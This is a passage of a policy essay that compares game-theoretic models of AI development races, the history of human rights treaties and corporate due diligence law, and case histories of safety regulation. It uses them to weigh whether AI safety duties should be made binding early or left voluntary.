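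Maxwell and colleagues studied American emissions of seventeen toxic chemicals whose release no regulation limited. These emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Emissions per dollar of output were lower in states with more conservation group members per head, as one would expect if the threat of a law was part of the reason firms cut emissions. This voluntary clean-up began after a federal law had made plants report their emissions, which made it easier for campaigners to inform themselves. The reporting law's contribution can't be measured because there are no comparable figures from before it. Still, the case fits better with the proposal to pass disclosure duties early than with relying on pledges alone.

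The model depends most on the assumption that companies can't reverse their voluntary measures. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind cleaner machinery built into a factory. An AI company's safety pledge is much easier to undo, as Google showed when it withdrew its promise on weapons and surveillance. If a company can make a pledge, wait for the coalition behind a law to disperse and then drop the pledge, the campaigners must organise all over again. Companies in the model also always lobby for weaker rules, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's call for mandatory national standards.

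### An evolutionary race with penalties

As Wildeford pointed out, a careful company may fall behind its competitors. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race between two teams to complete a fixed number of development steps. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The teams split a small market income every round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that wins by skipping precautions may cause a disaster, in which case it loses everything.

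In this evolutionary model, teams belong to a larger population and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The average payoffs per round below use Han and colleagues' main values and assume that careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Here p is the probability of a disaster.

| | Against a careful team | Against a careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless team | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

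Two careful teams earn 51 each, and two careless ones earn 77 × (1 − p) each, so both do better if both are careful once p is above about a third. But a careless team that meets a careful one takes nearly everything, so carelessness keeps spreading until p reaches about 78%. Between those values, teams race carelessly even though they would all prefer a careful race. For other speeds, the boundaries are roughly 1 − 1/speed and 1 − 1/(3 × speed). An earlier version of the model with more than two teams gave similar results, except that the zone in which teams are voluntarily careful disappeared as competitors were added.

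An obvious remedy is to penalise every team that skips precautions, which in the model slows that team down. This helps in the dilemma zone if the penalty is strong, but it also discourages carelessness when p is below a third, where Han and colleagues consider risk-taking better for everyone. They call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by penalising carelessness only at higher risks, but early on it doesn't know p, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

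Han and colleagues propose letting each team choose, before the race, whether to commit to safety. The commitment holds only if both teams agree. The rival or an institution penalises a team that commits and then cheats, but not one that openly refuses. Most importantly, teams willing to commit take precautions only if their rival also commits.

The scheme works because of this last feature. Careful teams that would commit stop being careful when they meet an open refuser, so the refuser can no longer exploit them. It earns 77 × (1 − p) against them, while two committed teams earn 51 each, minus a small amount for committing. Commitment therefore spreads when p is above about a third, which is where careful development starts to be better for both teams. Below that point the refusers win, which is the better outcome by the model's standard.

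The scheme works better than penalties that apply to everyone in two situations. If penalties are effective and take few resources to impose, it avoids over-regulation when risk is low. If penalties take many resources to impose, it reduces carelessness in the lower part of the dilemma zone, for instance at a 60% chance of disaster. When risk is high, teams are careful under both approaches. When penalties are inefficient, some teams make commitments and then break them.

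These commitments are voluntary only in that a team can decline to make them. Once made, they are enforceable, and Han and colleagues say they are closer to law than to ordinary soft law. The White House commitments had no penalties, so the model does not support them. A closer match would be an optional code that becomes legally binding on any company that signs it.

The case for leaving refusers alone depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless team. That assumption poorly describes the risks that frontier AI laws address. The July 2026 break-in hit Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, and most victims of a biological weapon would have no connection with the developer.

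The result changes quickly once harm to outsiders is counted. At a 10% risk of disaster, two careless teams earn about 69 each on average, compared with 51 for careful ones, so carelessness is the better outcome in the model. If each team's disaster would also harm outsiders by more than about 2.4 times what the team stood to win, carelessness becomes worse for society as a whole. Teams would still choose it, and the freedom to refuse under the voluntary scheme would be a loophole that lets them. The over-regulation argument is therefore weak for catastrophic risks, but stronger for AI products whose failures mainly hurt the company that sells them.

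### Choosing when to release

In Han and colleagues' model, teams choose whether to be careful. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) instead models the choice of when to release a system. The preprint, posted on 31 March 2026, has not been peer-reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete. Its results deserve less confidence than those of the published models, and one appears to be wrong.

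Qi models two companies that are each developing an AI system. The longer they work on it, the better it becomes, with diminishing returns, and the less harm it does on release. The company that releases first takes more than half the market. A company with no rival would wait until further improvement was no longer worth the delay. With a rival, each company wants to release just before the other, which moves both release dates forward until releasing first is no more profitable than releasing second. In the baseline case, where the first company to release gets 70% of the market, both companies release at time 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64. With the functions Qi uses, the systems reach about a third of their potential quality by the earlier date and over 90% by the later one.

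Qi then compares several policies. A minimum quality standard set at the right level produces the best outcome, because neither company can gain by rushing out a model that it isn't allowed to release. Voluntary commitments have no effect if they are only talk, but credible ones can move release to 2.40 and bring nearly the whole benefit of the standard. Credible here means that rivals can observe a breach and that a breach triggers a punishment. Qi's proof treats early release as impossible under such a pledge, which makes the pledge work much like a mandate. A tax on the harm each release causes closes only about half of the gap in welfare, because the advantage of going first remains.

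Qi claims that mandatory delays backfire. Under such a delay, a company must wait for a set period after declaring its model finished and can't improve the model during that time. Qi expects companies to respond by declaring their models finished earlier, so the public would get worse models on the same date as before.

The claim doesn't follow from the equations in the paper's appendix. The delay discounts the payoffs from leading and from following by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the comparison between them. The companies therefore declare their models finished when they would have without the law, and release models of the same quality, only later. In the baseline case, where early release does more harm than good, the later release would make society slightly better off. A waiting period might still backfire for other reasons, but this model doesn't show it.

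The results about standards and commitments depend on the assumption that a better AI system is a safer one. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, which more testing tends to remove. It is much less plausible for the dangers that frontier safety laws target, because a more capable system can also give more help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Another year of training may therefore make the released system more dangerous. The minimum standard would have to measure safety separately from performance, and Qi notes that the EU has struggled to write such standards. If nobody can say what a standard requires, it may in practice just delay release. Qi's model also covers only public release, so it leaves out harm that AI systems cause inside the company during testing.

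The race itself is less controversial. Qi cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause whenever safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. The willing teams in Han and colleagues' model behave similarly, since each is careful only if its rival is too.

Competition doesn't always make companies release too early, though. In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), two companies don't know whether their technology is safe, and each chooses whether to deploy now or run private tests first. The two technologies are similar, so a company that waits learns from what happens to the other. If deploying first brings a large advantage, both may rush. If private testing is imprecise, each may prefer to let the other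 take the risk, and then too few deploy for anyone to learn much. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessment may be justified, because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of going first.

Their model assumes that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product after the first period. This is true of a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but not of an AI model whose weights anyone can download, since the company can't get the copies back. A government that relied on learning from deployment would need stricter rules for downloadable models, and would need them in place before release.

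## The human rights record: treaties, courts and corporate duties

The formal models have to assume how much damage a backlash does, but human rights law provides some real evidence. Governments have spent nearly eighty years turning promises about rights into obligations, first for themselves and more recently for companies, and political scientists have long argued about whether this happened too fast.

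### From a declaration to courts

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. No state voted against it, though eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The declaration was not legally binding, which made it easier to accept. Its drafters wanted a binding agreement to follow quickly, but the Cold War and disputes over which rights to include delayed one until 1966. That year the Assembly adopted two treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and a second covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Both came into force in 1976, after each had received the required 35 ratifications.

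International criminal courts came later still. The UN set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, and the permanent International Criminal Court followed in 2002. Hopgood, Snyder and Vinjamuri, in their *Introduction* to the collection *Human Rights Futures* (2017), point out that states built protections for themselves and exemptions for the most powerful into each of these institutions. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, states accepted obligation long before they accepted much delegation.

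Western Europe moved faster, signing a binding convention in 1950 and setting up a court by 1959. But a government could join without letting individuals sue it there. Britain did not allow such suits until 1966 and France until 1981, and they became compulsory for every member only in 1998. These countries also had working national courts and elected parliaments from the start, so their success is weak evidence of what would have happened elsewhere. And nobody designed the slower worldwide sequence, so we can't conclude that the covenants lasted because they came late.

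### Snyder's theory

The political scientist Jack Snyder thinks activists misread this history. In *Human Rights for Pragmatists* (2022), he argues that rights prevail only when they serve the interests of powerful local groups. He told Glasberg (2023), in *A New Book Presents a Roadmap for Achieving Human Rights for All*, that the commercial middle class backed basic legal and civic rights, while organised labour backed social and economic ones. In his account, idealists defined the goals, but majority movements and reform parties achieved them through bargaining.

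Snyder expects rights to last only when four conditions are met: society has moved away from favouritism and repression towards impersonal rules, rights serve a dominant coalition, institutions exist to implement them, and a locally persuasive ideology supports them. If activists treat rights as binding before then, he expects the people who benefit from the old order to resist with little difficulty. They can describe the new rules as a foreign imposition, rally the public against them and write their victory into law. The activists then end up further from their goal than if they had waited.

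The coalition Snyder describes has to be organised as well as large, and Egypt is one of his examples. In the first round of the 2012 presidential election, the three candidates whom Snyder counts as appealing to potential reformers together won 49% of the vote, but they ran separately and without organised parties. The Muslim Brotherhood, which was organised, won the election. A year later the army removed it and set up a regime harsher than the one the protesters had brought down.

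Snyder's theory would be more useful if one could tell beforehand whether a coalition is strong enough. Otherwise, one can only infer a coalition's strength from whether its law survived. Hopgood and colleagues, who include Snyder, concede that statistical studies have no way to measure the power of "spoilers", those who can wreck a settlement, and that case studies have had only limited success. A legislator deciding whether to pass an AI mandate this year or next has the same problem.

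Robert Johansen, a peace researcher who wrote *Where the Evidence Leads*, raised two further objections in a 2023 exchange with Snyder. The first is that people who insist a right is already binding often create the coalition that supports it. Opponents of slavery, for example, didn't wait for favourable conditions. The second is that a right lost to a threat such as genocide or nuclear war may be lost for good, so claiming it immediately could be justified even if that produced some backlash. Leicht makes a similar exception for AI.

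Snyder answered with the example of the 1844 American presidential election. The abolitionist Liberty Party took about 3% of the vote in New York from Henry Clay, who wanted neither to abolish slavery nor to extend it. James Polk, who favoured extending it westward, won the state by about 1%, which gave him the presidency, and then acquired more territory for slavery by war. The example shows that uncompromising advocacy can set back its own cause, but not that abolitionists should have kept quiet for the previous decade, when they were building the movement that Lincoln's party later drew on.

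### Trials after civil wars

Snyder first tested the idea on the narrower question of how governments deal with massacres after a civil war. They can prosecute the people who ordered them, set up a truth commission, or grant an amnesty, either openly or by doing nothing. In *Trials and Errors*, Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003) examined 32 civil wars between 1989 and 2003 and compared each country's approach with ratings of its democracy and civil liberties. They concluded that "Justice does not lead; it follows."

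By a measure that Snyder and Vinjamuri call blunt, nine cases turned out well. Five involved some kind of amnesty, three relied on trials and truth commissions without an amnesty, and one had only a truth commission. The count can't show whether peace came because of the trials or despite them, so Snyder and Vinjamuri base most of their argument on individual cases.

The most important example is the tribunal for Yugoslavia. Two years after the UN created it, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of civilians at Srebrenica. In 1999, after the tribunal's first convictions, Serbian forces committed mass crimes in Kosovo. The tribunal also failed to persuade the public. In an April 2002 survey, 44% of Serbs thought that cooperating with it would help their country join the European Union, but only 20% thought cooperation was morally right. Snyder and Vinjamuri conclude that "trials work best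 when they are needed least", because they reduce abuses only where the groups that could disrupt a peace settlement are weak and the courts already work reasonably well.

They found less backlash than their theory might suggest, and say the worst fears appear exaggerated. Slobodan Milošević kept negotiating his withdrawal from Kosovo after the tribunal had indicted him. They argue that sensible politicians stopped before they provoked violence. For instance, peacekeepers left the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić at large after the president of the Bosnian Serb republic warned of uncontrollable unrest. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then account for either a backlash or the lack of one.

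Later events fit both sides' arguments. Serbia handed over Karadžić in 2008 and Mladić in 2011, when it wanted to join the EU, and the tribunal convicted both. Politics led, as Snyder would say. But the tribunal had indicted both men in 1995, and it could use those indictments once politics allowed because nobody had traded them away for an amnesty. A legal claim that can't yet be enforced may still be worth having, as long as its opponents don't cancel it in the meantime.

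Argentine courts convicted five leaders of the former military junta in the 1980s, but a backlash undid that progress for a time. Pressure for wider prosecutions alarmed the officer corps and, on Snyder and Vinjamuri's account, turned moderate opinion against further trials. Congress passed laws limiting prosecutions, and President Carlos Menem pardoned the junta's leaders. In 2003 Congress annulled those laws, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people. The first trials would have seemed premature in 1990, but they might now be considered the start of one of the most thorough efforts anywhere to hold a former regime accountable.

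Waiting also has requirements. Snyder and Vinjamuri find that amnesties, like trials, need political backing and institutions strong enough to enforce their terms. A country too weak to prosecute may therefore also be too weak to enforce an amnesty. Vinjamuri (2017) later proposed accepting compromises on justice when they have a reasonable prospect of bringing peace and strong support among the people most affected by the violence.

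### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink reversed Snyder's order in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). Their five-phase spiral model describes how an insincere commitment can become a real one. First, a government represses its opponents, who get information to organisations abroad. Under criticism, the government denies that outsiders have the right to judge it. When the pressure starts to reduce its aid or damage its reputation, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners. It then formally accepts human rights norms by ratifying treaties and changing its laws. In the last phase, its officials follow those norms routinely.

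The concessions matter because the government can't fully control how people use them. Once it claims to respect rights, it has to let monitors check this and must defend its conduct in terms of rights, and local activists can quote its own words back to it. Czechoslovakia's communist government published the two covenants in its official law register in 1976, presumably without intending to obey them. Charter 77's dissidents began their manifesto the following January by citing that publication.

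The non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975 gave dissidents across the Soviet bloc a similar opening. So the spiral model can start without a mandate, but it requires a written commitment and someone free enough to use it. These requirements limit what the model implies for AI, because few outsiders can see whether a company is keeping a safety pledge.

In their 2013 follow-up, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink accepted that pressure works less well in authoritarian regimes and in states that are very strong or very weak. They accepted the same where many scattered people commit the abuses, as with domestic violence, and where the population supports the government. Snyder has cited these limits as evidence that his opponents have moved towards his position. He still thinks commitments made before conditions are favourable may do harm, while Risse, Ropp and Sikkink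 think such commitments may do good later.

In another answer to the critics, Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim compared about a hundred countries in transition between 1980 and 2004 and found less repression in those that had prosecuted former officials. But prosecution is easier where groups that could disrupt the transition are weak, so some of the difference may have existed before the trials. Sikkink has also argued, most fully in *Evidence for Hope* (2017), that human rights look worse than they are because monitors find more abuses and apply stricter standards than they did in the 1970s. Statistical models that correct for changing standards show improvement, but Hopgood and colleagues reply that the models rest on heroic assumptions about the accuracy of data on past atrocities. Comparing AI incident counts from before and after a reporting law is likely to raise the same problem, because more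 incidents may be reported even if no more occur.

### What the statistics show

The simplest test is whether governments behave better after they ratify a treaty. Using measures of government repression from 1976 to 1999, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found what they call a paradox of empty promises. Governments often ratified treaties for show, and some then became more repressive. But links to international civil society were associated with better human rights practice, and the treaties had helped give civil society groups their standing. On this reading, a treaty helps mostly through these groups rather than through the government that signed it.

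Ratifying a human rights treaty doesn't show that a government means to comply. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, report that states with very bad records ratify at about the same rate as states with good ones, because ratifying is easy and brings some legitimacy. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, looked at only the most repressive states and found that the treaties mostly had no effect on them, even many years after ratification.

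Beth Simmons found a more encouraging pattern in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She studied several treaties, using statistical methods intended to account for governments choosing whether to ratify. She argues that treaties help by putting an issue on the national agenda and giving people grounds to sue and a reason to organise. The benefits appear mainly in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, where courts have some independence and activists have some room to act. Treaties add little in stable democracies, and nobody can safely use them in stable dictatorships.

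Other studies find that countries between dictatorship and democracy are often about as abusive as dictatorships, and that abuses fall only once democracy is nearly complete. Hopgood and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true if abuses are high early in a transition and fall later. Their survey of the field finds agreement on the background conditions, chiefly peace and democracy, but very little on tactics. Findings on shaming, for example, are contradictory. One study found that shaming made 29 genocides and mass killings less severe. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Snyder's theory, because a government in the middle of a massacre is unlikely to have a reform coalition.

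*Testing for Negative Spillovers* (Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons, 2020) examines how good the evidence is that promoting rights does harm. It tests a mechanism it calls counteraction, in which a government improves the right that outsiders are watching and compensates with abuses they aren't watching. For example, a government might allow more demonstrations but make more of the organisers disappear. The paper also discusses backlash, by which it means an angry public reaction, but doesn't test it, although researchers sometimes cite the paper as if it did.

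Earlier studies had inferred counteraction from two separate correlations. An intervention went with improvement in one right and with deterioration in another. But the intervention might have worsened the second right directly, by provoking a backlash, or the government might have been getting worse anyway. To separate the explanations, Strezhnev and colleagues assume a size for the direct effect, subtract it, and see how much is left for counteraction to explain. In its simplest form the calculation is

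effect of the first right on the second = (effect of the treaty on the second right − assumed direct effect) / effect of the treaty on the first right

They applied it to a 2013 study of ICCPR ratification by Yonatan Lupu, using 2,155 country-years (one country in one year) and a scale from 0 for frequent violations to 2 for none. States that had ratified scored 0.06 higher on freedom of association and 0.05 lower on disappearances. Both effects are small. The first is equivalent to about one ratifying country in seventeen moving up a grade. If the treaty had no direct effect on disappearances, the simple formula gives roughly −0.8, which looks like strong counteraction, but the full version of this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. If the treaty itself worsened the disappearance score by 0.05, perhaps through a backlash, the formula gives zero. The result would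 be significant only if the treaty itself had produced a sizeable improvement in disappearances that something else then cancelled out, which they considered implausible.

They also re-ran a 2008 study by Hafner-Burton on public criticism by Amnesty International, using 2,173 country-years from 1984 to 2001. Criticism had no significant effect on political rights, so governments had no improvement there to offset with other abuses. Criticism was associated with worse torture, killing, imprisonment and disappearances only in versions of the analysis that took less account of each country's recent trend. Amnesty presumably criticises governments that are getting worse, so those results may reflect which governments it criticises rather than the effect of criticism.

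This weakens two well-known claims of harm, but it isn't evidence against backlash. In the treaty example, backlash and counteraction are rival explanations for the same small deterioration, so ruling one out would make the other more likely. The test also can't rule out much, because the treaty's effect on freedom of association was itself rather weak statistically, which makes everything calculated from it uncertain. Simmons is also a leading defender of treaties, but the paper's argument that critics should meet the same standard of proof as optimists seems fair regardless. No study described here has measured how often binding rights law provokes backlash, a rate the formal models need.

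### A court without enough defenders

The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, is the clearest example of a court that went beyond its political support. Its judges took office in 2005. That year Zimbabwe amended its constitution so that owners could no longer go to court when the government seized their farmland. Mike Campbell, a white farmer, took his case to the tribunal in 2007, and 77 others joined him. In November 2008 the tribunal held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice and discriminated against them by race.

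Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported this to the summit of SADC's heads of state, the only body that could act on it. In August 2010 the summit instead ordered a review of the tribunal and let judges' terms run out without replacing them. The independent reviewers found the tribunal lawful, but the leaders suspended it altogether in May 2011. In 2014 they adopted a new protocol under which only states, not individuals, could bring cases.

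This was backlash on any definition, because it attacked the court rather than the ruling. On paper, the tribunal had strong obligation and delegation, since its decisions were final and binding, but it had weak precision. SADC's treaty mentioned human rights only as a general principle, and the member states had never agreed on a list of rights for the tribunal to enforce. The judges defined the rights themselves, in a case about land, white ownership and the legacy of colonial rule, issues on which many of the region's leaders sympathised with Robert Mugabe.

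Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer have compared the case with two other young African courts. When West Africa's regional court ruled against the Gambia over its treatment of a journalist, the Gambia tried to restrict the court's powers over human rights, but the other governments refused. East Africa's court survived an attack by Kenya, though its structure was changed. Alter and her colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how well regional officials, civil society groups and regional parliaments mobilised to defend the courts. All three courts were new when governments attacked them, so newness by itself doesn't explain the collapse. But the land question was also more contentious than the West African case, and three courts are too few to tell whether that or weaker mobilisation explains the difference.

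In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part in the tribunal's suspension and signing the new protocol. His successor withdrew the signature, but the tribunal didn't reopen.

### Duties on companies

Human rights rules for companies are a closer parallel to AI regulation than rules for states. The first attempt to make them binding also failed. In 2003 a group of UN human rights experts approved draft Norms that would have given companies duties much like those of states, with UN monitoring and compensation for victims. Human rights organisations supported the Norms, but the main international business associations and several governments opposed them. In 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights, which consisted of governments, declared that it had never asked for the draft, that the draft had no legal standing, and that the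 experts should not monitor compliance with it.

The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to recommend what to do next. He abandoned the Norms and thought treaty negotiations would take many years and might well fail. After six years of consultation he produced the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote in June 2011. They restate the existing duty of states to protect people from abuse by companies. Under the Principles, companies also have a responsibility to respect rights, which is an expectation of society rather than a legal duty, and victims should have access to a remedy.

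Ruggie's most useful idea for later legislators was human rights due diligence. A company should look for harm to people in its own and its suppliers' operations, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. The Principles recommend a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures, and Ruggie didn't intend everything to stay voluntary.

France made due diligence compulsory in 2017, four years after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands. Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses. France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines because Parliament had defined the duties too vaguely for a penalty, so the law is enforced through lawsuits. Anyone with an interest in the matter can ask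 a court to order a company to improve its plan, and victims can claim damages. A court first ruled on the substance of a plan in December 2023, when it ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan.

In 2016 the German government asked companies with more than 500 employees to introduce human rights due diligence voluntarily, and said it would consider a law if fewer than half had done so by 2020. Its survey found that between 13% and 17% had. Parliament passed a binding law in 2021.

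The European Commission proposed an EU-wide law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2022. In early 2024 Germany and several other governments withheld their support, and the proposal survived only after negotiators raised the size thresholds for the companies it covered. The directive entered into force in July 2024, and its first duties were due to apply three years later. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting it back. A first amendment that April postponed the first duties by a year. The European Parliament approved the final terms of the cuts in December 2025, and the member states adopted them in February 2026.

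| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | Final terms of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Start of duties | In stages, July 2027 to July 2029 | July 2029 |
| Right of victims to sue | Common EU rules | Left to national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Removed |
| Fines | National maximum of at least 5% of worldwide turnover | Capped at 3% of worldwide turnover |

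The companies still covered are roughly those that would have had to comply first, in 2027, and they now have two more years.

Part of this was ordinary revision. The final text limits the long questionnaires that large companies had been expected to pass down to small suppliers. The first amendment added a year to give companies and governments time to prepare, although the delay wasn't caused by a missing institution. Neither ordinary revision nor a lack of readiness explains the removal of the climate plans and the common liability rules. By the definition used here, the opposition to the directive was a backlash, and it partly succeeded. Business associations had campaigned against these parts before 2024 and resumed immediately afterwards, and in May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron both called for scrapping the directive entirely.

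### Why thirteen voluntary years didn't prevent the rollback

If soft law prepares the ground for hard law, as Abbott and Snidal argue, this directive should have been unusually safe from rollback. It came thirteen years after the Guiding Principles. Governments had unanimously accepted the underlying idea, consultants and lawyers knew how to apply it, and France had tried a national version. One explanation for the rollback is that companies learned less during the voluntary period than its length suggests. In the German survey, most large companies hadn't adopted the practice, so the directive imposed a new cost on them.

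The voluntary period did lead some companies to defend the law. In January 2025 a group that included Unilever, Nestlé and Mars asked the Commission not to reopen it, since they had already invested in complying. But companies that had waited far outnumbered them. Pledges are therefore a weak way to build a coalition, because careful companies gain a reason to want a law only if the others believe one is coming.

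Applying Snyder's theory means asking who gains. Most of the people the directive was meant to protect work in factories, mines and plantations outside Europe and can't vote in European elections. European advocacy groups spoke for them, but the costs fell on organised industries with jobs and voters in every member state. Soft law had done little to change this, because it had produced agreement mainly among experts, officials and company sustainability departments, who don't decide elections.

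The politics also changed between adoption and application. The European elections of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, and competitiveness and energy prices became the main concerns of EU economic policy. Qatar threatened to stop gas deliveries over the directive, and the United States used trade talks to press for changes to it. In October 2025 Parliament rejected a compromise among the centrist groups that had usually governed together. The centre-right then passed a weaker text with votes from parties further to the right. A longer voluntary stage could not have protected the directive from all of these pressures.

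A shorter gap between adoption and application might have better protected the EU's corporate due diligence directive. Legislators reopened it before any company had obeyed it or any victim had used it. France's duty of vigilance law took effect within about a year and still stands, though it is also easier for companies to accept because it has no regulator and no fines. The EU's AI Act had a similar gap to the directive's, and legislators also postponed its high-risk duties before they applied.

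The long route was not necessarily a mistake. It produced a binding law for Europe's largest companies, though a much reduced one, whereas the more ambitious Norms of 2003 failed. Those companies must comply 26 years after the first draft, if the date doesn't change again.

### States and AI companies as subjects of obligation

Governments choose whether to ratify a treaty, but companies must obey a statute whether they agree or not, and the state has police and courts to enforce it. We can therefore infer little from ratification statistics about how an AI company would respond to a legal duty. The statistics may be more relevant to voluntary commitments, where companies also choose whether to sign and signing also demands little of them. A company's signature on such a commitment, like a dictator's on a treaty, is poor evidence of what it intends to do.

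The SADC tribunal had to ask the governments it judged to enforce its rulings. An AI regulator answers to politicians rather than to the companies it supervises, but those politicians may want the companies to grow quickly. Unlike a state, which can't leave its own territory, a company can also threaten to withhold its products or build its data centres elsewhere.

Human rights treaties seem to work mainly through people inside the country, such as judges, journalists and opposition parties. An AI company's staff, customers and investors can push it to keep a promise, but they have no independent court or free press inside the firm. In this respect a company is more like an autocracy than a democracy, which suggests that a pledge without any supporting law will have little effect on the least careful companies. Whistleblower protection and reporting duties partly make up for the lack of a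 court and press by getting information to people who can act on it.

How well a law works also depends on what it demands. Lupu expected courts to protect speech and assembly better than they prevent torture, because governments can hide torture more easily. Similarly, a regulator can tell at once whether a developer has published its safety framework, but a dangerous test inside the company may be invisible to outsiders. This is a reason to expect early disclosure duties to work better than early conduct duties, unless the regulator has its own access to the company.

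States also face less of the competitive pressure in the racing models than AI companies do, because a state that stops torturing prisoners doesn't lose customers to one that continues. Voluntary restraint should therefore be less stable among AI companies.

AI mandates have one advantage over the due diligence directive, in that the people they protect include the voters of the country that passes them. Those voters could suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease as much as anyone, but they may not feel the risk strongly enough to defend a law against an organised industry.

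## Four histories of safety regulation

Safety regulation is a closer comparison for AI than human rights law, because governments have been imposing it on companies for more than a century. The four cases here took their steps in different orders. American regulators used a device in cars to make people wear seat belts before any state required them to by law. Congress tightened drug law in steps over 56 years, each time giving the new powers to an existing agency. Biologists restricted genetic engineering themselves, then a funding agency made safety rules a condition of its grants, and Congress never passed a law. The ozone treaties began without binding cuts and became strict within seven years.

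### The seat-belt interlock

Congress gave the federal government power over car safety in 1966, and from 1968 new cars had to have seat belts. Few people wore them, so the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began promoting equipment that protects people automatically, such as air bags and belts that fasten themselves. This equipment was at an early stage, and both drivers and politicians disliked it. As a stopgap, NHTSA required that from 15 August 1973 every new car without automatic protection have an interlock, a device that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. Carmakers chose interlocks over automatic protection, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

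The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) says the seat-belt interlock was introduced in unfavourable conditions. Only 12% to 15% of people wore belts, no state required them to, many found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors that detected passengers were unreliable. By some reports belt use still rose to about 60%, presumably in the cars that had the interlock. But some drivers learned to disable it and others wrote to Congress. Jerry Mashaw, who co-wrote a history of American car safety regulation, says Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. TIME's *SAFETY* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. In October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight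 seconds.

This was backlash in the sense used here, because opponents removed the rule and took a power away from the agency. The anger came mainly from the industry's customers. The equipment and the public's habits weren't ready, but NHTSA itself was functioning, so this was not a case of premature load bearing.

Congress also gave itself a veto over future rules on automatic protection. Successive transportation secretaries issued, delayed and withdrew such rules until 1983, when the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had dropped the latest one without adequate reasons. In 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole brought back the requirement that carmakers phase in air bags or automatic belts, but the government could cancel it if, by 1989, two-thirds of Americans lived in states that required people to wear belts. To avoid the cost of air bags, carmakers lobbied for such laws. New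 York's took effect that December, and by the end of 1995 every state except New Hampshire had one for adults. The states missed Dole's deadline, so the rule on automatic protection also remained. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in 2002. The Transportation Research Board attributed the rise largely to the state laws and well-publicised enforcement.

The backlash against making people wear belts was therefore largely over within about ten years, but the backlash against the interlock has lasted more than fifty. The U.S. Code (2009) still limited buzzers to eight seconds, a restriction Congress removed only in 2012. In April 2026 the Code still barred regulators from requiring an interlock. The limit on buzzers had no scientific basis, according to the Transportation Research Board, and General Motors' surveys found that 70% of drivers buckle up some time after starting the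 car. Manufacturers were free to install stronger devices voluntarily, but in 2004 none was developing an interlock, partly because they remembered the backlash of 1974.

The state laws required the same behaviour as the interlock but were enforced much less often. A driver who ignored the law risked an occasional fine, and in most states the police could not stop a car for that reason alone. The interlock applied to every trip, even backing out of the garage. Because it affected only drivers who didn't already buckle up, it inconvenienced more than four in five when it was introduced but would have inconvenienced about one in four by 2002. A strict rule can therefore become easier to impose after a milder one has changed people's habits, although many people died in crashes during the years in between.

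Users would not notice most of the duties that legislators have proposed for AI developers, such as testing models before release. Rules that interrupt people directly, such as identity checks, seem more likely to provoke a revolt like the one in 1974.

### American drug law from 1906 to 1962

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused an outcry over conditions in meat-packing plants. The Act banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade. Congress made the Bureau of Chemistry responsible for enforcement, though its scientists knew how to analyse food but had never regulated anyone. The bureau's head, Harvey Wiley, expected that chemists would find violations and explain them to the offenders, most of whom would then correct them (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938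 Food, Drug*).

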